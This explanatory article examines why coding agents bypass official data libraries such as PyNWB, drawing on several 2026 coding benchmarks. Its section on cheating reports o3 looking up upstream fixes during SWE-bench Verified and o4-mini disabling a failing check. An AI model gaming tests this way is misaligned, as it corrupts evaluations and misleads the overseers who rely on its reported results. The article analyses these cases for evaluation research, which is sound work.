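# Why AI agents bypass provided APIs and process raw data directly, and what this means for reproducibility and oversight

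## What it means for an agent to bypass a provided library

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, checks the output, and repeats these steps until it judges the task finished. Researchers and companies now give these agents whole datasets to process. The makers of a dataset often publish software for reading it, but coding agents often ignore that software and write their own code to process the stored files directly. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, a benchmark of coding agents on neuroscience data, Zhang and Branson (2026) reported that agents "often bypassed the provided APIs" even when the software was installed. This matters to anyone who relies on the result, because nobody else has used the agent's newly written code.

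### Agents, harnesses and libraries

A language model alone only produces text. A harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is software that connects the model to files, commands and tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. In Zhang and Branson's main experiment, Claude Code and Codex each processed eight datasets, three times per dataset. The median run took about an hour, with roughly 180 steps for Claude Code and 340 for Codex. The agent had to produce a script, which is a file of code that someone else can rerun, and the dataset that the script generates.

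A *function* is a named piece of code that takes some input and returns a result. To call a function, a programmer needs to know its name and what input to give it, but not how it works inside. A *library* is a package of functions that other programs can call, which saves programmers from rewriting them. Its *API* (application programming interface) is the set of functions its makers intend people to use. Online services also have APIs. An *official library* is one that a dataset's makers, or a research community, provide for reading and processing the data.

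An agent that bypasses a provided library is like a visitor to an archive who takes a box from the stacks instead of asking the archivist for it. The papers in the box are the same either way, but the archivist knows that the boxes from one year are mislabeled, and a visitor who doesn't ask may not find out.

### One file, opened two ways

Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) is a format that neuroscientists use to share recordings between laboratories. *A NWB-based dataset and processing pipeline of human single-neuron activity* (Chandravadia, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used it to publish the activity of 1,863 neurons from 59 epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in the brain so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at a series of pictures, then indicated which pictures in a second series they had seen before. Each session was saved as one file.

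An NWB file is usually also an HDF5 file. HDF5 is a general format for large scientific data, with groups that work like folders, datasets that hold the numbers, and attributes that hold notes about them. So there are two ways in. PyNWB is the official NWB reader for the programming language Python. The other tool, h5py, is a Python library that opens any HDF5 file, whatever the subject. Caltech's *Example file format*, a page of teaching material, opens one session from this dataset with both. The session covers 33 neurons and 150 pictures. In outline, the h5py route looks like this, with the result after the # sign:

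```python
import h5py
f = h5py.File("session.nwb", "r")
f["units/spike_times"][()]
# 118,870 numbers in one undivided list
```

A spike is a single firing of a neuron, and each number is the time of one spike. The list joins the spikes of all 33 neurons end to end. The PyNWB route looks like this:

```python
from pynwb import read_nwb
nwb = read_nwb("session.nwb")
nwb.units.get_unit_spike_times(10)
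# the spike times of one neuron only
```

The information that separates one neuron from the next is in the file as well. As Chandravadia and colleagues explain, a second list, `spike_times_index`, gives the place in the long list where each neuron's spikes end. Python counts from zero, so the neuron at position 10 owns the stretch between the end of neuron 9 and its own end. Two more lines of h5py therefore get the same answer as PyNWB:

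```python
ends = f["units/spike_times_index"][()]
f["units/spike_times"][ends[9]:ends[10]]
```

An agent that writes these two lines does PyNWB's job by hand and gets the correct result. If it had written `ends[10]:ends[11]` instead, it would have got the neighbouring neuron's spikes and no error message. Caltech wanted a rough count of spikes across all electrodes while each picture was on the screen, and the undivided list was enough for that.

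*Raw data* here means the stored files as their makers released them, read without the official library. The data in those files may already be processed. In this study, electrodes recorded voltage 32,000 times a second, and the researchers filtered the signal, detected the spikes in it and sorted them by neuron before saving anything in NWB. An agent that opens the finished file with h5py is still working from raw data in this sense.

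The same teaching page also contains a mistake about a *convention*, an agreed meaning that the data do not show by themselves. For each picture in the second series, the file stores a 0 or a 1. The h5py passage from Caltech takes 0 to mean that the person had not seen the picture before and 1 to mean that they had. Chandravadia and colleagues give the opposite meanings, with 0 for old pictures and 1 for new ones. The code still runs and the chart looks normal, but the labels on two of its curves are swapped.

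PyNWB would have only partly protected against this mistake. Its official tutorial, *Reading and Exploring an NWB File*, opens another session from the same dataset, and displaying the file there shows a written description of every column, including what 0 and 1 stand for. The h5py listing on the Caltech page shows only names, sizes and number types. But the descriptions are stored in the file, so h5py can also read them if the user requests them. PyNWB also returns the same unlabeled 0s and 1s, so a hurried user could make the same mistake with the official library.

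### What an official library can do besides reading

Units are the plainest case. Recording equipment tends to store whole numbers, which mean nothing physical until someone scales them. The source code of PyNWB has a function for this, `get_data_in_units`, which computes

value = stored number × conversion + offset.

In an example from the documentation of MatNWB, the official reader for the MATLAB programming language, the equipment amplifies a signal 8,000 times and then represents the range from −2.5 to 2.5 volts as whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The conversion factor is 2.5 / 32,768 / 8,000, or about 9.54 × 10⁻⁹, so a stored 16,384 stands for roughly 0.00016 volts. Here too, the library converts stored numbers to volts only if the user calls the right function, because PyNWB's plainer `.data` returns them unconverted.

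Some NWB files store a time for every measurement, while others store only a starting time and a sampling rate. One PyNWB function handles both, returning the stored times if there are any and otherwise calculating them. Someone reading the second kind of file with h5py has to calculate the times themselves. PyNWB also raises an error or a warning when the number of measurements differs from the number of time stamps.

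A library can also filter out invalid records. In NWB, a table may point to a stretch of a recording by giving a starting position and a length, with −1 for both if the stretch is missing. PyNWB returns nothing for such an entry, but code that takes the values literally will try to read a stretch of length −1. A large consortium's library can go further and leave out whole recordings that its makers consider unusable, so users never see them.

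Formats change, and a library can keep track of the versions. PyNWB and MatNWB put a copy of the format's rules into each file they write, according to NWB's overview documentation, and MatNWB uses that copy when it reads the file. A hand-written loader that hard-codes the path `units/spike_times` works only while that path exists.

Finally, provided tools can verify and record data transfers. The download tool for the DANDI Archive, which hosts this dataset, compares a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) to check that the copy arrived intact. A library that fetches data from a server can also log who requested which file and when. This log helps anyone supervising an agent, but it doesn't record what the agent reads by other means once the files are on disk.

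None of this shows that results come out wrong without the library. When Zhang and Branson required agents to use official libraries, the agents' results did not measurably improve.

### A definition

An agent bypasses a library when it uses its own code to do what an available official library is meant to do. The term refers only to which code did the job, not to the agent's motive, whether it had permission, or whether its answer was right. Most of the confusion around the term comes from assuming that it implies one of these.

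Which library is "official" depends on the dataset, so the same PyNWB call can be the official way to load one dataset and a bypass for another. For one of their experiments, Zhang and Branson wrote a prompt that required agents to use official libraries, and applied it to the four datasets that had one. For two datasets in NWB format, the prompt required PyNWB and prohibited loading with h5py. A third dataset, from the Allen Institute's brain observatory, also consists of NWB files, but the institute has its own library, the AllenSDK, and the prompt prohibited opening the files with either h5py or PyNWB.

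A library is "available" if the agent could have used it in that run. The benchmark's agents worked on machines that already had PyNWB, the AllenSDK and several other libraries installed. An agent is not bypassing a library if its machine doesn't have one and it has no way to install one.

The definition also applies to each step separately. PyNWB reads NWB files but is not a statistics package, so an agent that loads spikes with PyNWB and then writes its own code to count them in 50-millisecond windows has not bypassed the library. Many scientists divide the work in the same way. The Caltech page describes using specialised libraries to access and organise data, with a preference for home-made methods for the analysis.

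An agent bypasses a library when its own code takes over the library's part. Counting every appearance of "h5py" in an agent's script as a bypass would wrongly include usage shown in the official documentation. DANDI Archive's *Streaming and interacting with NWB data from DANDI* opens a remote file with h5py and passes it to PyNWB, which interprets the data. PyNWB also relies on h5py internally and returns h5py objects when a user requests a large array.

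Bypass overlaps with *reimplementation*, which is writing new code that repeats what existing code already does. The two lines that cut out neuron 10 are examples of both. An agent that writes a second date-formatting function in a project that already has one is reimplementing but not bypassing, because there is no official library to bypass. An agent can also bypass a library without fully reimplementing it, for example by reading stored voltages with h5py but failing to apply the conversion factor.

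In computer security, "bypass" usually means getting round a control that keeps people out, which is mostly an unhelpful way to understand it here. Zhang and Branson put the raw files in the agents' working folder and told the agents to explore them. Opening one of those files with h5py was not unauthorised access, although looking at anything outside the project directory would have been, because the instructions prohibited it.

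Bypassing a library can also mean bypassing a safeguard when the library itself protects the data. To guard patients' privacy, Chandravadia and colleagues changed the day of every session to the first of the month before release, so PyNWB and h5py both return the altered date. If they had instead left the true dates in the files and written a library to hide them, an agent that read the files directly would have seen those dates, and its choice of software would have breached confidentiality. Anyone who puts safeguards in a library assumes that people and agents will use it.

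### Bypass and instructions

Suppose an agent has PyNWB installed, but its task description never mentions the library. If the agent uses h5py instead, it has bypassed PyNWB, even though it has broken no instruction. Limiting the word "bypass" to cases where someone had asked for the library would exclude most of the behavior observed in the neuroscience benchmark. The broader definition can make an innocent choice sound like misconduct, though, since using h5py directly "works just fine" according to the Caltech page.

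The main prompt in that benchmark told agents to match the processing in the original paper and its code, and warned that assessment would depend on this. It also advised them, when possible, to "import or copy code" from the paper's scripts, but it did not require the official library. An agent could therefore bypass the library and still follow the prompt, for example by reading the files with h5py and ending up with the same trials, neurons and units as the paper. It could also load everything through the library and violate the prompt by discarding the wrong trials. A reviewer can detect bypass by looking at which functions the script calls, but checking whether the agent followed this prompt requires comparing its processing with the paper's, which takes much longer.

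An agent that studies the library and then writes its own code is harder to classify. In data from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that records from mice, a choice of +1 means that the mouse went left and −1 that it went right, the reverse of what most people would guess. Zhang and Branson found that all three Codex runs on these data learned the convention from the source code of `ibllib`, the consortium's library, and labelled the choices correctly. If an agent learns the convention this way and then writes its own loader, it has used the library as a reference but still bypassed it, because the agent's own code loads the data. When the library's makers later fix a fault in their function, everyone who calls the function and updates the library gets the fix, but the agent's loader remains unchanged.

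An agent that bypasses a library after being told to use it is also disobeying an instruction, which gives a supervisor reason to worry about more than the data. The stricter prompt included the line "USE THE PYNWB API", so continuing to use h5py would have been disobedience. Agents complied in nearly all runs, with only minor violations. Bypassing under the ordinary prompt therefore looks like a choice agents make when the prompt leaves it to them, with little sign that they are unwilling to follow instructions.

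### Bypass and cheating

A coding agent can also invalidate a test by consulting a library. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the results of a search for cheating in its own records of agent evaluations. One of the evaluations was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real past bug in a publicly available library. Later versions of each library already contain the fix, and the agents had internet access so that they could install other software the tasks needed. OpenAI's model o3 used that access to get the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and read the fix there. CAISI found that o3 solved two of 498 tasks with the help of such a look-up, and found no such cases for the other models in the comparison.

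CAISI classes this as *solution contamination* because the agent solves the task with information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and that a realistic setting would not offer. In *grader gaming*, which CAISI treats separately, the agent earns a good mark without solving the task. For example, when OpenAI's o4-mini faced a bug in which an internal check kept failing, it disabled the check.

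The look-up is the more puzzling of the two because so little about it seems wrong. o3 used the connection for its intended purpose, installing software. A sensible programmer working outside a test would start by upgrading to the version with the fix. NIST's *Background* to the findings explains why this still counts as cheating. A measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the prompt contained an explicit rule or what the model understood. SWE-bench Verified is meant to measure how well an agent repairs bugs that nobody has repaired yet. A copied fix earns the mark without demonstrating that ability, which also makes comparisons unfair to models that kept to the spirit of the task.

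This notion of cheating deliberately carries little moral judgment and concerns only the score. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions as a separate issue that is important in real use.

By this standard, the agents that opened NWB files with h5py were not cheating. Zhang and Branson wanted to know whether agents could turn published data into a correct new dataset, and the raw files were among the materials they provided. Reading those files gave away no answers, whereas reading the experts' solutions, which the evaluators compared with the agents' work, would have. The o3 case was the opposite of a bypass, because the problem was that the agent paid more attention to the official code than the evaluators had expected. But whether a bypass counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. If a benchmark were built to measure how well agents can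 work with PyNWB, an agent that got every answer right through h5py would have defeated its purpose, even if the prompt never mentioned h5py.

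## How often agents rewrite existing code in ordinary software work

An agent that bypasses PyNWB when reading specialised NWB files might behave differently with code that programmers use every day. Three benchmarks from 2026 test coding agents on ordinary software work, where the existing code is a function in the same project or a well-known library. None involves reading a published dataset, so their numbers don't transfer directly, but they help show whether Zhang and Branson saw a general habit of coding agents or something peculiar to neuroscience.

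### Functions that already exist in the project

Programmers usually add to an existing repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. A good addition calls the functions that are already there. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the RepoReuse benchmark to measure whether agents do this.

RepoReuse has 75 chains of five tasks, or *turns*. Each chain takes place inside one of five widely used Python libraries, such as seaborn, which draws statistical charts. At every turn the agent gets a description of three new functions and has to write them in a new file. Each turn is a fresh session of the same agent, with no memory of the earlier conversation. The files remain, so the code the agent wrote at turn 1 is part of the project at turn 2.

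For each turn, a model wrote a reference solution that has to call existing functions, and an automatic check confirmed that it did. The functions the solution calls are the *targets*. From turn 2 onward, each turn has about two targets from the original repository and two or three from the agent's own earlier work. The turn's description never names the repository targets, so the agent has to find them. It lists the agent's own earlier functions, with their inputs and outputs, and encourages the agent to reuse them.

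Ma and colleagues calculate two rates for every turn, separately for repository targets and for the agent's own functions:

reuse rate = targets that the new code calls / all targets

recall = targets whose source code the agent read during that turn / all targets

Reading one line of a function's body is enough for recall, and calling a function five times counts the same as calling it once.

Duplication is harder to detect automatically, because a rewritten function rarely looks the same as the original. RepoReuse goes by what the two versions call. The agent has reimplemented a target if its new code doesn't call the target but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls. (The rule ignores Python's built-in functions, and it applies only to targets that call at least three others.) Over the whole set of chains,

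duplicated-chain rate at turn *t* = chains with at least one reimplemented target by turn *t* / all chains.

Suppose the reference solution for turn 3 calls two repository functions, A and B, and two functions that the agent wrote earlier, C and D. The agent reads A, C and D, and its new code calls A and C. Recall, the share of the reference functions that the agent read, is 1/2 for the repository and 2/2 for the agent's own code. Reuse, the share that its new code calls, is 1/2 for both. The agent never found B, but it read D and wrote new code instead of calling it. If D calls five functions and the new code calls four of them directly, the agent has reimplemented D, and the chain counts as duplicated from turn 3 until it ends. If four out of ten chains are duplicated by turn 3, the duplicated-chain rate is 40%.

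Ma and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, which made eight combinations and 3,000 turns. Averaged over the eight, the results were:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Repository targets reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own earlier functions reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with duplicated logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents soon stopped reading the repository's code but kept calling nearly as much of it. Ma and colleagues think the agents picked up those calls from their own earlier files. The agents' use of the repository's code was already incomplete at turn 1, when they missed more than a third of the targets.

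Agents in all eight combinations read at least 98.9% of the functions they had written themselves, but their reuse of these functions still fell by 8 to 24 points between turn 2 and turn 5. In one seaborn chain, an agent wrote a function at turn 4 that centres numbers within groups by subtracting each group's average. Turn 5 required summaries of centred values and listed that function by name. The agent read the whole function, then rewrote the grouping and centring from scratch. Its file was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference solution, and passed all ten tests.

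Accumulation alone could explain the growth in duplicated chains, even if agents did not become more likely to duplicate code. A chain that contains a copy keeps it, so the share of chains with copies cannot fall. If agents had a constant 13.8% chance of duplicating something at each turn, independent of earlier turns, 1 − 0.862⁵ of the chains, or about 52%, would contain a copy after five turns, which is almost exactly the observed share. Whatever the cause, maintainers still have to repeat every later correction in each copy.

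Pass rates barely changed from turn to turn, so a benchmark that only runs tests would have missed these failures to reuse code. Across models, though, more reuse went with higher pass rates. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused the most code and passed the most tests, about 91%. Qwen3.7-plus failed to reuse around half of the repository targets and a third of its own functions, and passed about 71%. A stronger model might be better at both, so this doesn't show that reuse makes the code correct.

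Ma and colleagues also varied what the agent was told about its earlier work, using Qwen3.7-plus in a harness called OpenCode. With no note about its earlier functions, the agent reused 30.0% of them. With the usual list of descriptions, it reused 67.8%. With the complete source code of every earlier file pasted in, it reused only 29.2%, and by turn 5 nearly 95% of the chains contained duplicated logic. The list came with encouragement to reuse and the pasted source did not, so the experiment can't separate the effects of format and encouragement. The share of tests passed stayed between 70% and 73% throughout. A drawback of the list was that agents given it opened half as many files as agents with no note and reused less of the original repository (50.5% against 58.9%).

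How much of this applies to official data libraries depends on the targets, and the repository targets are a poor match. Ma and colleagues deliberately took them from undocumented internal parts of each library, beneath the public API, and rejected any task that an agent could solve from the functions' short descriptions alone. PyNWB, by contrast, has tutorials and a public API. An internal seaborn function is therefore much harder to find than PyNWB, and an agent that overlooks one hasn't bypassed an official library by the definition used here.

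The agent's own earlier functions are a closer match to a provided API, because the agent knows where they are and what they do. Agents still did not reuse about one in six of them at turn 2 and nearly one in three at turn 5. However, these agents were only mildly encouraged to reuse the functions, whereas agents in the neuroscience benchmark were explicitly told to use PyNWB and almost always did.

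RepoReuse's test for duplication would also miss most bypasses of a data library. It detects a rewritten function by the helper functions that both versions call. If an agent extracts one neuron's spikes with two lines of h5py, its code calls hardly any of PyNWB's internal functions, so the test would not detect the bypass. Within RepoReuse itself, the test misses cases where an agent rewrites a target together with all its helpers. It also counts new code as a copy if that code needs the same helpers for a different purpose. The duplicated-chain rate is therefore a rough indicator and could be too high or too low.

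### Libraries that the instructions tell agents to use

A mature, documented library should be easier to build on than seaborn's internals. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether agents can write good libraries for one another, but they also measured how well agents use mature, documented ones.

The benchmark LibraryDesignBench has two phases. In the design phase, an agent gets up to four hours to write a library from a list of required features, choosing the function names and structure itself. In the evaluation phase, three less capable agents write programs with the finished library, with a limit of one hour and $2.50 per program. The benchmark includes 15 libraries to design, in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Haskell, and 242 programs to write with them.

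One of the 15 is a Rust library for command-line programs. Its evaluation phase has 13 such programs. One must accept the same option in four spellings, including `-n docs` and `--site-name=docs`, and print its help text in 72 columns. With a good library, a program can do most of this in a few calls.

Each library in the benchmark has a human-written counterpart that programmers already use, which Orlanski and colleagues call the *production library*. The production library is pandas for data tables and clap for Rust command lines. Experts, with some help from agents, used the production libraries to write a short reference solution to every problem.

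The score for one program is

score = *q*² × *ρ*

where *q* is the share of tests that the program passes and *ρ* (rho) is its simplicity. To get *ρ*, the benchmark compares the program with the reference solution on four measures. These are the number of lines, two different counts of branching, and Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of names and operators. On each measure it divides the reference's figure by the program's, caps the result at 1, and then averages the four. A program that is twice the size of the reference on every measure has *ρ* = 0.5. If it passes 90% of the tests, its score is 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, which the tables show as 40.5.

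Squaring *q* penalizes mistakes heavily. A program the same length as the reference that passes 80% of the tests scores 64, which is less than the 67 for a program that is 50% longer but passes them all.

To have something to compare the new libraries with, Orlanski and colleagues had the same three agents solve the problems with the production library and with no library at all:

| What the agents had | Tests passed | Simplicity | Score | Cost per problem |
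|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production library | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 | $0.24 |
| No library | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 | $0.10 |
| Library by Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 | $0.17 |

A mature library made the programs simpler but no more correct, since the differences in tests passed are within the margin of error. It also added about $0.14 to the cost of each problem. All three agents worked through two to three times as much text with the production library as without one, and on three of the 15 tasks they scored higher with no library.

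Even with the production library, agents wrote much more code than the experts. Their simplicity score of 61.5 is equivalent to that of a program about 1.6 times the size of the reference on every measure. Without a library, the equivalent is about 2.2 times, so the library closed roughly half of the gap between the agents' programs and the experts'.

This happened under instructions that strongly favoured the library. The prompt described the finished program as a "thin adapter" around it and told the agents to read the documentation first. At the end, they had to check every function, loop and branch they had written for a library call that could replace it. LibraryDesignBench therefore measures how much code agents still write by hand after being told not to, and can't show how often they would choose a library on their own.

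A companion test, LibraryUseBench, gives eight models the production libraries and a shorter prompt that asks only that they use the library and write little code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 66.9. A separate run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in the Codex harness provides the most detailed record of what a model does under this prompt. Luna's programs used 55% of the library functions and other named parts that the experts' solutions used. Another 36% never appeared in anything Luna read from the library, and the remaining 9% appeared there but were not used.

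Luna never opened the library's files in 24% of attempts, but 92% of the programs from those attempts still imported the library. These attempts all involved well-known libraries, including pandas and Beautiful Soup, which extracts information from web pages, and Luna worked from what it remembered of them. It neither opened nor imported the library in about 2% of all attempts. Complete bypass is therefore rare when the instructions name a library. Agents much more often import the library and still write by hand some of what it could have done.

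### Whose fault the extra code is

Extra code isn't always the agent's fault, since a library may lack what the program needs or make it awkward to get. Orlanski and colleagues had an AI auditor judge the main cause of the extra code in 810 programs, all of which passed some tests, failed others and were longer than the reference. The audit covered only libraries that agents had designed, not the production libraries.

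The auditor attributed 64% of the cases to libraries that had something close to the right function but made it rigid or hard to use. A rigid function might round or sort its results in a way that no setting can change. One that is hard to use might need so much surrounding code that calling it saves the agent nothing. Only 14% of the cases involved a missing capability. In about 18%, the library offered a shorter way that the agent failed to find or recognise. The remaining 3% were due to bugs in the library.

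These shares probably make the libraries look worse than they were, because the auditor had to classify each failure by the smallest change to the library that would have prevented it. Almost any mistake can be traced to the library that way, including mistakes in the coding agent's reasoning about the task. The auditor was a single GPT-5.6 Luna agent that judged each case once, and nobody compared its judgments with a person's. Every program in the sample failed at least one test, so the audit doesn't cover programs that were correct but too long.

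A separate analysis of 180 programs found 13,562 lines of code in which agents had rebuilt something. Of these lines, 41% duplicated a capability that the library contained but that was well hidden or broken, so an agent could have avoided the work only by finding or repairing the existing function.

People have usually used an official data library for years and complained when its functions were too rigid, so we can't assume that PyNWB is at fault for 64% of the code agents write around it. But the types of problem found in ordinary software may well occur in data libraries too. For example, if a library loads whole sessions in one fixed arrangement, an agent that needs a different arrangement has a reason to read the file directly.

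LibraryDesignBench tests whether agents can do a library's programming themselves, not whether they can do without the knowledge the library contains. Its equal pass rates are therefore the finding most likely to mislead people who work with data, because they seem to show that an agent gets the same answers with or without the official library. Orlanski and colleagues designed the problems so that an agent could solve every one without a library, and they checked that the task description and workspace files contained enough information to pass every test. Published datasets don't come with that guarantee. An agent that has to infer a convention from the numbers alone, such as which sign means "left" in the mouse recordings, can write excellent code and still get the convention backwards.

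### Programs that agents build from nothing

The third benchmark, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), tests what happens when an agent has to keep extending its own program. The agents start with an empty folder, and nobody tells them which libraries to use. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called *checkpoints*. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints require the tool to support other programming languages, search by the structure of the code, and automatically correct what it finds. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to redo much of it.

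The descriptions specify only what a user of the program would see, and the agent decides how to structure the code. The agent never sees the tests. Each checkpoint starts without the earlier conversation, so the agent has only the new description and the code from the previous checkpoint. Unlike RepoReuse, SlopCodeBench has no original project by other programmers and no list of earlier functions to call.

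It measures the quality of the code in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines in the program. *Structural erosion* captures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every branch. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 12, which weighs 12 × √100 = 120, and ten functions of 9 lines with complexity 2, which weigh 2 × √9 = 6 each. Its erosion is 120 / 180, or 67%.

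None of the 15 models passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is severe because each checkpoint repeats the tests from all the earlier ones, so an old mistake keeps counting. If only the new tests count, the figure for GPT-5.5 is 28.1%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the solve rates are already out of date.

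Verbosity rose during 75.5% of runs and erosion during 77%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories. The repositories also got worse less often and by smaller amounts. This comparison is loose because the people who wrote the repositories were not solving the benchmark's problems. Prompts that asked for better code reduced verbosity at the first checkpoint by up to about a third, but verbosity then grew just as fast.

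Like RepoReuse, SlopCodeBench finds that agents repeat themselves as a program grows. It is much less informative about whether they use existing libraries. If an agent writes its own spreadsheet reader when pandas would have worked, verbosity and erosion would not necessarily increase, as long as the code is neat and written only once.

On 16 November 2026, the German web magazine Dr. Web published a much higher figure in an article by Dobler (2026), *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* ("AI agents rewrite existing library functions"). According to the article's summary, agents rebuild existing library functions in 73 to 100% of solutions. The article is tagged SlopCodeBench, but the summary attributes the figure to "new benchmarks" in the plural and doesn't explain what they counted. SlopCodeBench's two quality measures wouldn't produce such a figure, because they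 don't record which library functions were available.

Without a definition of which solutions count, the range of 73 to 100% can't be used to estimate how often agents bypass libraries. If one rebuilt function is enough for a solution to count, nearly all long programs will count, even when the agent used libraries for almost everything else. In RepoReuse, a duplication rate of about 14% per turn led to duplication in 50.8% of chains for the same reason. The range could therefore come from agents that rebuild library functions constantly or from agents that do so only occasionally.

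Gabriel Orlanski, the lead author of both SlopCodeBench and the library benchmark, calls models "allergic to libraries" in an article by the data company Snorkel AI and wonders why they don't use pandas. Orlanski also describes a problem in which agents write a calculation at the first checkpoint and are explicitly told to use it at the fifth. Many write it again instead, and get it wrong. The seaborn case in RepoReuse is very similar, apart from the wrong answer. These are one researcher's impressions, but Orlanski has seen a great many runs.

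The remark about pandas is harder to reconcile with Orlanski's own later data. In the LibraryUseBench problems that involve pandas, every program imported it. But the LibraryUseBench prompt names the library and asks the agent to use it, whereas SlopCodeBench's standard prompt asks only for a solution and a record of its software dependencies. The prompt similarly affected whether Zhang and Branson's agents used PyNWB.

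## Why agents write their own processing code

A prompt that doesn't mention a library leaves the agent free to use it or not, so the wording alone can't explain why agents so often write their own code. The agent may never find the right function, or may know general tools such as h5py much better. Writing a short loader may take less work than learning an interface, and may score just as well on tests. An agent may also open a file directly to see what is in it, or because the library made the task harder. These causes can act together, but each would lead agents to bypass a library under different conditions.

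### Nobody asked for the library

Agents may bypass libraries because users usually ask for a result without specifying a method. If so, explicitly asking for the library should prevent most of these bypasses. In Zhang and Branson's benchmark, agents nearly always used the official libraries when the prompt required it, which rules out refusal as the explanation. That prompt also included the libraries' documentation, so the result rules out inability only for agents that have the documentation.

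Orlanski and colleagues varied the request in smaller steps, giving GPT-5.6 Luna the same problems and production libraries under four prompts. The prompts, from mildest to strictest, were LibraryUseBench's short prompt, one that suggests reading the documentation first, one that tells the agent to search the library before writing anything by hand, and the prompt from LibraryDesignBench.

| | Mildest | Mild | Firm | Strictest |
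|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that never opened the library's files | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Attempts that read documentation or examples before writing | 13% | 88% | 87% | 100% |
| Experts' functions that Luna used | 55% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Experts' functions that Luna came across but didn't use | 9% | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| Experts' functions that Luna never came across | 36% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
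| Tests passed | 85.9% | 87.3% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Cost per problem | $0.082 | $0.105 | $0.111 | $0.149 |

A few lines of instruction were enough to make Luna read the documentation in most attempts. But even under the strictest prompt, it did not use 22% of the library functions and other named parts that appeared in the experts' solutions.

Agents were free to bypass a library when no one asked them to use it, but that doesn't explain why they did so this often. In the neuroscience benchmark, the ordinary prompt may have contributed by steering them toward the raw files. The text shared by all datasets named no library for reading the data. Agents had to work out how the data were organised, including "all files, formats, hierarchies", and write checks that loaded the original files separately from their conversion script. The ban on looking outside the project directory may also have mattered,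 because the libraries were outside it, in the system's Python installation. An agent that took the ban literally would not have opened PyNWB's source code to learn how it works.

Laboratories don't always use official libraries themselves. If a paper's code opened its files with a general tool, an agent that copied that code, as the prompt advised, would also have bypassed the library.

### The agent doesn't find the function

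An agent can't call a function that it doesn't know exists. If this were the main reason agents write their own code, they would use nearly every provided function they came across, and reading more would lead them to use the rest.

Agents can easily miss useful functions because of how they search. Orlanski and colleagues examined 412,802 commands from 10,164 attempts to write programs with production libraries. Between 64% and 87% of the agents' search patterns looked like the names of functions or other parts of code, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. The agents were mostly checking for names they already expected to find, which can confirm a function they remember but rarely turns up one they don't know. An agent that needs voltages from an NWB file and has never heard of `get_data_in_units` would have to search for something like "volts" or "conversion" to find it.

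Agents also decide too early that a library lacks a capability. In 88 to 91% of cases, Luna first made such a claim before writing any code. In a sample of 150 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, only 22 to 38% of these claims followed a search for the capability.

One problem used tantivy, a Rust library for searching text. The program needed stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that a search for "run" also finds "running". At low reasoning effort, Luna searched the library for "Stemmer" but kept only the first 100 lines of output, which cut off the relevant part. It concluded that tantivy had no stemming and scored 0. All six attempts at medium or high effort used the built-in stemmer and scored between 79 and 96.

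Even when agents find a function, they often don't reuse it. In RepoReuse, Ma and colleagues found that agents were more likely to reuse repository functions they had read than ones they hadn't. But the same agents read almost all of their own earlier functions and still rewrote some.

The audit of 810 programs written with agent-designed libraries found 149 cases where the agent missed a shorter way that the library offered. In all but one, the shorter way had appeared in something the agent read. In 55, the agent saw the function, but its description didn't express what the task needed in the task's own terms. In 41, the agent saw an adequate description, but it didn't affect the agent's decision, for example because it was buried in a long output. In most of the others, the agent had several similar functions to choose from and nothing to indicate which one fitted.

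These agents were told to read the library first, so the audit understates how often an agent without that instruction would never find a function. For agents that do read the library, recognising that a function does what they need seems harder than finding it.

The neuroscience agents are less likely to have overlooked whole libraries, since the `.nwb` extension identifies the format and the software was on the machine. But an agent can know that PyNWB exists without knowing what it would gain from using it.

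### The model knows general tools better

Language models learn to program largely from public code. Scientists across many fields use NumPy, pandas and h5py, while hardly anyone outside neuroscience uses PyNWB or the AllenSDK. A model should therefore have seen far more examples of the general tools, and what it learned about a specialised library may be incomplete or out of date. If this is why agents write their own processing code, they should bypass rare libraries more often than common ones, and good documentation should narrow the difference.

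Models seem to use general data tools by habit. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) compared the libraries that models imported for benchmark tasks with those in the reference solutions. In 35 to 45% of the tasks for which models imported NumPy, the reference solution didn't use it. These tasks often needed only simple calculations. So models don't avoid libraries in general, and they even import some they don't need. However, the result doesn't show that models used NumPy in place of a specialised library, and a reference solution is only one of several good ways to do a task.

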